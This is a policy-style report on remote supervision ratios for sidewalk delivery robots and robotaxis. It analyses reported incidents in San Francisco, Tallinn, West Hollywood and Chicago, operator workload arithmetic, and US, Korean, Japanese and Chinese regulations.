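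During the power cut, Waymo paused its service, told its cars to pull over and returned them to their depots in waves. Afterwards, it began giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they would cross dark junctions with less hesitation. This reduces the number of requests but also removes some human checks at those junctions. At the hearing, the company said it had also created a system to handle the most urgent problems first. Its representatives would not disclose the ratio of remote operators to vehicles, how long the stalled cars had blocked traffic, or when the company would have enough capacity to respond faster.

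The ratio probably did matter in San Francisco, because the cars had requested help and had to wait for it. Without the request times and the number of agents, it is impossible to calculate how much a lower ratio would have helped. In the same power cut, most robots in a delivery fleet could have waited on the pavement, but those already in the road would have been in the same position as Waymo's cars.

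### When robots block one another

According to a commentary from Stanford University's Center for Internet and Society, some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others. Operators may therefore have to move particular vehicles first, which is difficult if the system treats each one as a separate case, as an ordinary request queue does. If ten robots are stuck in a line, nine of the requests may be impossible to resolve until someone moves the robot at the front. Ten operators with one robot each would then do no better than one operator working from front to back.

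On 31 August 2026, a runner filmed Coco's delivery robots clustered on a pavement in Chicago. Coco apologized and said that a "deployment error" had made several robots reroute at once as they left their station to start the day, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026).

Coco did not say how many robots were involved, how long they stood there or whether operators moved them. Its explanation suggests a shared fault rather than a shortage of operators, so assigning fewer robots to each operator would probably not have prevented the cluster. More operators might have cleared it sooner, if there was room to move the robots one at a time. Software that releases robots from the depot at intervals would be a cheaper solution.

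### The Tallinn bus crash

In the most serious delivery robot accident reported in 2026, a Starship robot drove onto a crossing in Tallinn while the pedestrian light was red, at about 6 p.m. on 26 October. A bus driver braked sharply, and standing passengers fell. Up to nine people were injured, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026). The bus also hit the robot, which reportedly continued its delivery (Wilkins, *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries*, 2026).

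According to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, Starship blamed the evening lighting, an illuminated advertisement and how the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up from the robot's position. The company rerouted its robots to avoid the junction while it investigated. This was sensible because other robots with the same software could have made the same mistake there.

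None of these reports mentions an operator watching the robot before the crash. If the robot misread a red light as green, nothing would have triggered a request for help, and operators who only answer requests would have learned of the problem too late, however few robots each of them supervised. An operator who looked at ten robots in turn would have had this one on screen at most a tenth of the time. Even if the operator had been watching at that moment, the robot would have travelled about two metres into the road before a stop command took effect, and it might have stopped in front of the bus.

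An operator could have prevented the crash more reliably by checking the light before the robot left the kerb. Such checks take time, so the number of robots per operator would matter again. If each robot crosses six roads an hour and each check takes 15 seconds, checks for ten robots would take a quarter of an operator's time, and checks for 20 would take half. An operator who approves hundreds of crossings per shift might also stop looking properly.

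Operators may have played a part after the crash. Tallinn's transport company says the robot left the scene before the police came. Starship, citing its data, says someone moved the robot to a safe place beside the road, where it stayed for several minutes. But IT之家's *送货无人车闯红灯致9人受伤，Starship公司甩锅广告牌、否认肇事逃逸* (2026), which relays an Argentine newspaper's report, says the robot stayed at the scene for about ten minutes before contacting its support team, who then moved it off the road. If this is right, help came very late, either because the robot was slow to call or because nobody was free. Starship's account gives no sign of a delay. The robot's log and the control room's records would show which version is correct.

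Another crash in Tallinn, in July 2026, is a useful comparison because a remote driver was already in full control, steering a taxi for a company called Bliq from about 15 km away. IntelliNews' *Estonia's first remote taxi crash highlights legal grey areas* reports that the taxi stopped at a red light, then went through the junction and collided with a car in a bus lane. Other traffic had blocked the car driver's view of the taxi. Nobody was hurt. The operator was driving only one vehicle, which is the lowest possible ratio.

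### The mobility scooter in West Hollywood

On 12 September 2025, Mark Chaney, a disability advocate with cerebral palsy, was riding his mobility scooter in West Hollywood, California, when a Serve delivery robot kept swerving into his path. As he accelerated to get round it, the robot stopped and he ran into it. He said his scooter had not worked properly since, according to Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025).

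Serve replied that its robots are designed to navigate safely around wheelchairs and other mobility devices, and that it regretted falling short of this. It said the software that predicts where pedestrians are going, so that the robot can give way, had instead made the robot get in Chaney's way. The robot then detected him close by and came to a full stop, which Serve calls its "fail-safe state" but which was dangerous for someone accelerating close behind.

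Chaney said the robot backed into him after the collision, according to Fox Business' *Man with cerebral palsy films delivery robot colliding with mobility scooter*. Serve denies that the robot reversed, according to *Viral West Hollywood Delivery-Bot Collision With Man Using Mobility Scooter* on the news aggregator Particle.news.

The reports do not say whether a supervisor was watching. The robot swerved several times, so a supervisor who was watching might have had time to act. The best instruction would have been to pull over early and wait. A late "stop" command would have had the same effect as the automatic stop. If supervisors responded only to alerts, the first alert may have come with the impact. In that case, having fewer robots per supervisor would have brought help sooner but would not have prevented the collision.

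### What disabled pedestrians are asking for

Chaney said he did not want to sue and only wanted to travel along a public pavement safely and without obstruction. He asked Serve to set up an accessibility council to discuss how its robots behave around people with mobility difficulties. Serve has promised to do so and to improve the robots' navigation. Neither promise involves closer supervision of the robots.

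He uses crutches for short distances and said the jolt could have made him fall if he had been on them that day. His video drew more than 26 million views in under two weeks, and he received death threats and accusations that he had staged the collision. Other disabled people may hesitate to report an incident after seeing how the public treated him.

For *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, Cheon and Shin (2025) spent a week walking with delivery robots in each of two districts of Seoul. They found that pedestrians consistently had to make way for the robots, which rarely moved aside and instead played a car horn sound or a recorded request to pass. In the busier district, the robots were about knee-high and many people did not look down, so near-collisions and last-moment sidesteps were frequent, even though an employee was monitoring the two to five robots there from a distance.

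A fleet can therefore have few collisions because pedestrians get out of the way. Someone who uses a wheelchair may not be able to step aside, and a blind person may not know that the robot is there. The ratio matters to them even when no robot hits anyone, because a stopped robot can block a narrow pavement until an operator is free. In the earlier example, the mean wait is 39 seconds with ten robots per operator and almost three minutes with 20. An able-bodied person can walk round the robot, but a wheelchair user may have to wait or go into the road.

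### Other injuries and damage

Wilkins reports that a 73-year-old woman in Arizona is suing Starship, alleging that one of its robots pushed her to the ground and then rammed her repeatedly as she tried to get up. If the robot did hit her more than once, an operator might have stopped it after the first impact, but an operator with several robots might have been busy with another one. Making robots stop automatically after any contact, and stay stopped until a person has checked the cameras, would protect people better than giving each operator fewer robots.

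The AI Incident Database records an earlier injury in the same state. In 2024, a delivery robot suddenly changed direction at Arizona State University and caused an employee to fall. An operator would have had almost no time to react to a sudden turn, even with only one robot to watch.

In March 2026, delivery robots in Chicago and elsewhere broke bus shelter glass without hurting anyone. OECD's *Autonomous Delivery Robots Crash Into Bus Shelters, Causing Property Damage* (2026) attributes the crashes to the robots' navigation systems, but its summary is AI-generated and does not mention operators. Clear glass is hard for cameras and lasers to detect, so the robots may have had no warning to send to an operator.

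Faster help could have made more difference in another case from September 2025, when someone filmed a Serve robot blocking a fire engine on an emergency call in Hollywood. A free operator might have moved the robot within seconds of an alert. There is no public information on whether the robot sent an alert or how long it took anyone to respond.

### Why accident rates can't be compared across ratios

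The known accidents are a poor sample. Chaney's collision became news because he filmed it, and a camera on the bus recorded the one in Tallinn. The Tallinn entry in the Machine Record, a public register of robot incidents, is based on four press reports, with no document from a regulator or court. The near-collisions in Seoul are publicly known only because two researchers were walking beside the robots.

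Even a complete list of accidents would not show which ratio is safer. Over a year, a fleet with five robots per operator might cause six injuries in a million robot-hours, while a fleet with 20 per operator causes three in 250,000. The second fleet would then have twice the injury rate. No delivery robot company appears to have published its robot-hours, intervention rate and ratio together with its accidents, so outsiders cannot make this comparison.

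Differences between fleets would also distort the comparison. A company may assign more operators to robots that are new, unreliable or working in crowded streets. The fleets with the fewest robots per operator could then have the most accidents, even if the extra operators were preventing many more. Knowing how often the robots needed help would make it easier to allow for this. The fairest test would vary the ratio at random between shifts, with the same robots in the same district.

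Injuries are probably too rare for a company to test whether they become more frequent when each operator supervises more robots. Suppose there is one injury per 100,000 robot-hours with five robots per operator, and the rate is 50% higher with ten. A company would need about 15 million robot-hours, split equally between the two ratios, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. During those hours, its robots would injure nearly 200 people. Serve has 812 robots out on an average day. If each worked 12 hours a day, the test would take more than four years.

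Counting near misses would give an answer much sooner. If they were 100 times as common as injuries and rose by the same proportion, the same fleet would need only about 16 days. Software would have to find them in the robots' recordings, because an operator watching more robots would notice fewer near misses.

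## What do laws require of the remote operator?

Laws on delivery robots usually require a company to have someone who can monitor its robots or take control of them, but they rarely limit how many robots that person may supervise. Japan comes closest to a fixed limit. Its economy ministry, METI, says one operator can currently monitor up to four robots at once. The operator provisions in Iowa, Arizona, Louisiana and North Carolina don't specify how many robots one person may supervise.

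### What US states mean by monitoring

By May 2023, 22 US states had passed laws that allow delivery robots under certain conditions, according to *Navigating the Last Mile*. The states word the operator's duty differently, and the differences could greatly affect the teleoperation ratio.

North Carolina has some of the strictest wording. Under the North Carolina General Assembly's *Personal delivery devices authorized; operation; equipment*, a robot "shall be monitored by an operator" who can take remote control. Read literally, this requires someone to monitor every robot whenever it is out. The Arizona Legislature's *Operator* requires only that a human agent of the company be "capable of monitoring or exercising physical control". The Louisiana State Legislature's *Operator of personal delivery device* is similar but also requires that person to be trained.

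An operator who waits for help requests from robots would fit Arizona's wording more easily than North Carolina's. But the North Carolina section does not specify whether monitoring means watching video or just receiving status data. If the operator had to look at each robot for five seconds every minute, one person could monitor at most 12 robots, with no time left to help any of them. If receiving status data were enough, the law would allow one person to monitor hundreds.

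Other states are less strict and let an operator monitor a robot without controlling it. The Maryland Department of Transportation's *Personal Delivery Devices* defines an operator as someone who exercises "active or passive physical control or monitoring", which could well include a person who only answers alerts. In the copy of Utah's law published by Counsel Stack, the operator controls or monitors the robot. The Iowa Legislature's *Personal Delivery Devices* (2021) requires that an employee or other agent be able to monitor and control the robot, and that an agent do one or the other while the robot is in use.

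Pennsylvania initially requires much closer supervision. For the first 180 days after the state authorizes a robot, an operator must stay within 30 feet (about nine metres) of it and keep it in sight, according to OTMA, a transport association in Pittsburgh. One person therefore cannot supervise robots spread across a city during that period.

Limits on speed and weight are more precise than the duty to monitor, and some are high. A 2017 Wisconsin bill covered only robots under 36 kg (Wisconsin Legislature, 2017), while Iowa's 2021 law allows about 250 kg. Iowa and North Carolina let robots travel at 32 km/h on some roads. At that speed, a robot would cover nearly 12 metres before an attentive operator's brake command took effect, assuming a one-second reaction and 300 ms of latency. Neither state's law requires more operators for faster robots.

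### Local rules

An Iowa city probably could not set its own ratio of robots to remote operators. State law lets local authorities ban robots from roads and pavements where they would be dangerous, but it does not let them add restrictions that conflict with the state's rules. Maryland gives local governments a larger role, since companies must obey local laws and give each county and municipality 30 days' notice.

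*New regulations could be coming for delivery robots in Miami-Dade County* (Cabrera, 2026) reports that the Florida county has been considering speed limits and restrictions on where robots can operate and how they idle. Commissioners expected to take a final vote on 17 November 2026, according to Hits 97.3 (2026), in *Miami-Dade Delivery Robots Could Soon Face New Speed Limits and Fines!* If the idling restrictions covered robots waiting for help, a company with too few remote operators would risk breaking them.

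### South Korea certifies the robot

South Korea used to require staff to accompany robots in trials. In July 2022, the government announced that it would drop this requirement (Lee's *Government to Lift Delivery Robot Regulations*). Changes to the Intelligent Robots Act took effect in November 2023, and robots with a safety certificate now have the legal status of pedestrians (Daum's *Robots can now legally roam Korea's sidewalks*). Smart City Korea's *자율주행 실외 로봇 배송 Autonomous Outdoor Delivery Robot* (2019) gives the upper limits as 500 kg and 15 km/h, and robots over 100 kg must stay below 10 km/h, the limit that applied to Baemin's older model.

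The certificate covers only what the robot has been shown to do. Hyundai obtained one for its MobED Pro in June 2026, but its application left out the test for pedestrian crossings, so the robot may not use them. The operator must also be able to see the robot, because it has only a short-range radio link (Shin (2026), in *HyundaiMotor's Robot Hits the Streets*).

None of these conditions concerns the number of robots per operator. Baemin's new model is certified, and one person supervises the company's whole fleet of more than 20 robots, so any Korean limit would have to be higher than that.

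### Japan's limit of four

Japan has had a separate legal category for "remotely operated small vehicles" since April 2023. METI's *令和４年改正道路交通法（遠隔操作型小型車の交通方法等）の概要* sets out the main rules. A robot can be up to 120 cm long, 70 cm wide and 120 cm high, not counting its sensors, and must be unable to exceed 6 km/h. It must follow pedestrian signals, give way to pedestrians and have an emergency stop button that people can reach from the front and back. Before operating the robot, the company must notify the prefecture's public safety commission, which oversees the police.

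The legal definition of remote operation also requires that an operator be able to move the robot forwards and backwards, turn it, stop it and change its speed, according to Shimane Prefectural Police's *遠隔操作型小型車の遠隔操作による通行の届出等に関する事務処理要領について* (2024). A remote stop button alone is not enough. Every robot in this category therefore needs tele-driving equipment, even if its operators almost always use tele-assistance.

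When a company gives notice, the police check how many robots one person can operate, how the company trains its staff and how it would later identify who was operating a particular robot. They also check that operators can always meet their legal duty to use the controls properly and avoid endangering others. The directive sets no maximum number of robots per operator.

The limit of four seems to come from industry certification instead. The Robot Delivery Association, an industry body, normally examines a company's robots, and the company attaches the association's certificate to its notice. The police also accept other objective evidence, such as the maker's specifications. Under the association's *遠隔操作型小型車 RDA安全基準等策定状況* (2023), a maker declares its own upper limit and must explain why the system can support that many robots. If the number changes, the association reviews the system again.

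The Robot Delivery Association's *活動報告*, presented in May 2026, describes the present arrangement as one operator visually monitoring four robots at all times. The association is studying a move to a larger, unspecified number without constant monitoring, and wants to know whether the other robots can keep driving while the operator helps one of them.

Whether all the robots must stop when the operator helps one greatly affects how much is gained by giving each operator more robots. Suppose they must, and each robot needs one minute of help for every 20 minutes it drives. A fleet of four would drive for five minutes on average and then stop for one minute, so it would stand still a sixth of the time. A fleet of ten would stand still a third of the time, and a fleet of 20 half the time.

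### Adding one robot at a time

Robots outside this category, such as those that are too fast, need a police permit for trials on public roads. The most detailed official rules in this report on supervising several robots are the conditions in Kagoshima Prefectural Police's *歩道走行型ロボットの公道実証実験に係る道路使用許可の取扱いについて* (2023). National criteria for these permits were still in use in April 2026, according to the National Police Agency's *歩道走行型ロボットの公道実証実験の取扱いについて* (2026).

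Before one person can supervise several robots, the company must have run each robot safely in the same place with its own operator. It then normally adds one robot at a time and applies for a new permit at each step. The operator must be able to see and hear what is happening around all the robots at once. The company also needs a plan for the other robots while the operator drives one, such as stopping them automatically or having a second operator take over.

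If a system does not need constant monitoring, the company must also define when a robot needs its operator and how the operator will find out. The robot must then either warn the operator in time to respond or stop by itself before it reaches that point. These requirements cover problems the company can foresee, but not a collision that the robot fails to detect.

Trials can go beyond four robots. In January 2025, Panasonic obtained a police permit for one operator to supervise ten robots simultaneously across several areas. DRONE's *パナソニック、日本初の10台の自動搬送ロボットを同時遠隔操作。複数地域の公道で実証実験* (2025) describes this as a first for Japan. The permit allowed Panasonic to test that ratio but doesn't show that the test found it safe.

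### Estonia and China

*Navigating the Last Mile* reports that Estonia was one of the first countries to allow delivery robots and to pass laws on how they share pavements with pedestrians. Laws on how robots behave in public do not necessarily specify how many people must be in the control room.

In December 2023, China's transport ministry issued trial guidelines that require at least one remote safety operator for every three fully driverless taxis. This ratio does not apply to delivery robots on pavements.

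The table compares the main rules for delivery robots. "Not stated" means that the provisions described above give no figure.

| Place | What the operator must do | Top speed on pavements | Weight limit | Most robots per operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Carolina | Monitor the robot and be able to control it | 16 km/h | Not stated | Not stated |
| Iowa | Monitor or control the robot, and be able to do both | 10 km/h | About 250 kg | None |
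| Maryland | Exercise active or passive control or monitoring | Not stated | About 250 kg | Not stated |
| South Korea | Not stated | 15 km/h, or 10 km/h above 100 kg | 500 kg | Not stated |
| Japan | Be able to drive the robot, and operate it safely | 6 km/h | Size limits instead | Four at present, apparently through certification |

### How a rule about crossings limits the ratio

A law can limit the ratio without mentioning it. Some places require a human operator to handle road crossings, and this takes up the operator's time even if the robot could cross perfectly well alone. The largest number of robots one person can serve is then

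$$N = \frac{3600 \times u}{c \times s}$$

where $u$ is the share of the operator's time available for this work, $c$ is the number of crossings each robot makes per hour and $s$ is the number of seconds the operator spends on each.

Suppose a robot makes one trip an hour, with four crossings each way. Approving a crossing takes 15 seconds and driving the robot across takes 45. In the table, the operator is busy at most 70% of the time, first with only the crossings and then with three one-minute interventions per robot per hour as well.

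| Work | Operator approves each crossing | Operator drives each crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Crossings only | 21 robots | 7 robots |
| Crossings and other interventions | 8 robots | 4 robots |

Better navigation software could eliminate the other interventions, but it could not raise the ratio above the figures in the first row. To go higher, the company would have to shorten each crossing or choose routes with fewer crossings. The limit also depends on when the robot calls its operator. If it calls on reaching the kerb and they both wait 30 seconds for a green light, approval takes as long as driving, and the limit falls from 21 robots to seven. Calling when the light turns green avoids this, if somebody answers before the light turns red again.

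Requiring operators to approve every crossing could prevent crashes like the one in Tallinn, but an operator with 21 robots would have to approve 168 crossings an hour, or one every 21 seconds. A rule that applied only to busy or badly lit crossings would leave more time for each decision.

### Who is responsible when a supervised robot causes harm

Iowa, Arizona and Louisiana treat the company as the legal operator when deciding whether a robot has broken traffic law. The person supervising the robot remotely becomes the legal operator only if they control it in a way that falls outside their job, for example by chasing someone with it as a prank. Customers do not become operators by ordering a delivery.

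This does not settle who pays for an injury. Iowa treats an injury claim like one arising from a pedestrian's conduct, so the injured person would probably have to show that someone had been careless. A lawyer could argue that the company was careless if it gave one operator more robots than they could supervise. Records of how long robots waited for help would then be important evidence.

Companies must also carry insurance. Iowa requires at least $500,000 of liability cover, while the minimum in Arlington County, Virginia, is $100,000, according to the county's *Personal Delivery Devices (PDDs) in Arlington*. If nine people were hurt at once, as may have happened in Tallinn, the Arlington minimum would come to about $11,000 each. South Korea also requires insurance, according to *Mobile Sidewalk Robots Approved in South Korea* (Evans, 2023).

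Japanese law places duties on the individual operator, and companies running trials must teach operators that they always bear the legal responsibilities of the person driving. An operator supervising four robots therefore has these responsibilities for all four, although they can drive only one at a time. This seems hard on the operator, because the company decides how many robots to assign.

In Japan, the police can give an operator instructions by telephone or through the robot, and an operator who disobeys can face a penalty. Saitama Prefectural Police's *遠隔操作型小型車の遠隔操作を行う者に対する指示の基準等* lists examples. If a robot has stopped in the road, an officer can tell the operator to finish the crossing or turn back. Officers can also give instructions when an operator is drunk or distracted by a phone, or when a robot uses sounds or lights to make pedestrians move aside, as robots in Seoul did.

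The public safety commission can act against the company too. If an operator's mistake led to a collision, the commission could order better training. If faulty equipment caused a robot to cross on a red light, the commission could bar the company from operating until it repaired the fault. The commission can also inspect the control room and demand communication records and staff rotas, which would show how many people were actually on duty.

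### What companies must report

In Japanese trials, a company must report an accident to the police immediately and stop the robot involved, along with any others that might have the same fault. It must also keep sensor data, communication logs and records of what the operator did, so that investigators can work out the cause. These records could show whether the robot had sent a request for help and how long the request went unanswered.

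Under the Robot Delivery Association's guidelines, companies also report accidents and legal violations to the association. In May 2026 the association was preparing a scheme to collect accident data from certified robots, share the lessons and revise its standard if necessary. Iowa's chapter on delivery robots does not require companies to report accidents, interventions or staffing. Without such a requirement, a regulator may know little more than the public about whether assigning more robots to each operator causes harm.

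### What safety standards cover

The Japanese association's standard has a section on supervising several robots. Only one person can control each robot at a time, and operators must be able to tell which robot each video comes from. The system must notify them when a robot needs help, and it must be able to bring a robot to a safe state. Makers also have to state how much latency their system can tolerate and what happens when latency exceeds that limit.

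These requirements reduce the chance of several mistakes seen in experiments, such as two people commanding the same robot. But the published outline lists no limit on utilisation and no maximum response time, so the maker decides what counts as a manageable workload.

An international standard, IEC 63281-2-2, is also in development. It will cover safety requirements and test methods for "autonomous cargo e-transporters", a category that includes delivery robots. In May 2026, the association expected a final vote soon.

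### A fixed cap or proof of fast responses

A fixed cap is attractive mainly because an inspector can check it in one visit by counting the robots in service and the operators on duty. It does not depend on data from the company, so it is useful for a new service that has none. A low cap also keeps spare staff on hand for bad days, such as the snowstorm in the earlier example.

However, a cap on robots per operator is unclear unless it defines which robots count. If it counts only the robots an operator is watching, a company can assign the operator more robots that stay off the screen until they need help. A cap also treats a robot that needs help every ten minutes the same as one that needs help once a day, so making robots more reliable doesn't let a company assign more of them to each operator.

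A cap also doesn't depend on whether operators share their work. The next table shows how much sharing matters in the earlier queueing example.

| Arrangement | Robots per operator | Requests that wait over 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| One operator alone with 4 robots | 4 | 9% |
| One operator alone with 10 robots | 10 | 30% |
| Two operators sharing 20 robots | 10 | 15% |
| Five operators sharing 50 robots | 10 | 2% |

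A cap of four would allow the first arrangement and ban the last, even though robots in the last one get help sooner. A rule on response times would do the opposite. For example, it could require a company to answer 98% of requests within 30 seconds, with a stricter target for robots in roads. Response times would also provide evidence much faster than injuries, which are far rarer. If 100 robots each made three requests an hour, a ten-hour day would produce 3,000 response times.

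But response times cover only the problems that robots report. A company could improve its figures by making its robots less likely to call for help, or by measuring only from when a request reaches an operator's screen. Response times should therefore be measured from when the robot stops, and the count should include robots that stopped without calling. Regulators would also need to stage faults that the robots do not report, and test what happens when half the fleet calls at once. Without such tests, the five operators with 50 robots could meet the target while noticing less of what happens on the street than one person constantly watching four.

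A regulator could combine the two approaches by starting each company with a low cap and raising it as the company passes these tests, first in ordinary service and then in a simulated mass stoppage. Japan's trial permits already work in steps like this. The missing part is a published target for how quickly operators must respond before the company can add another robot.
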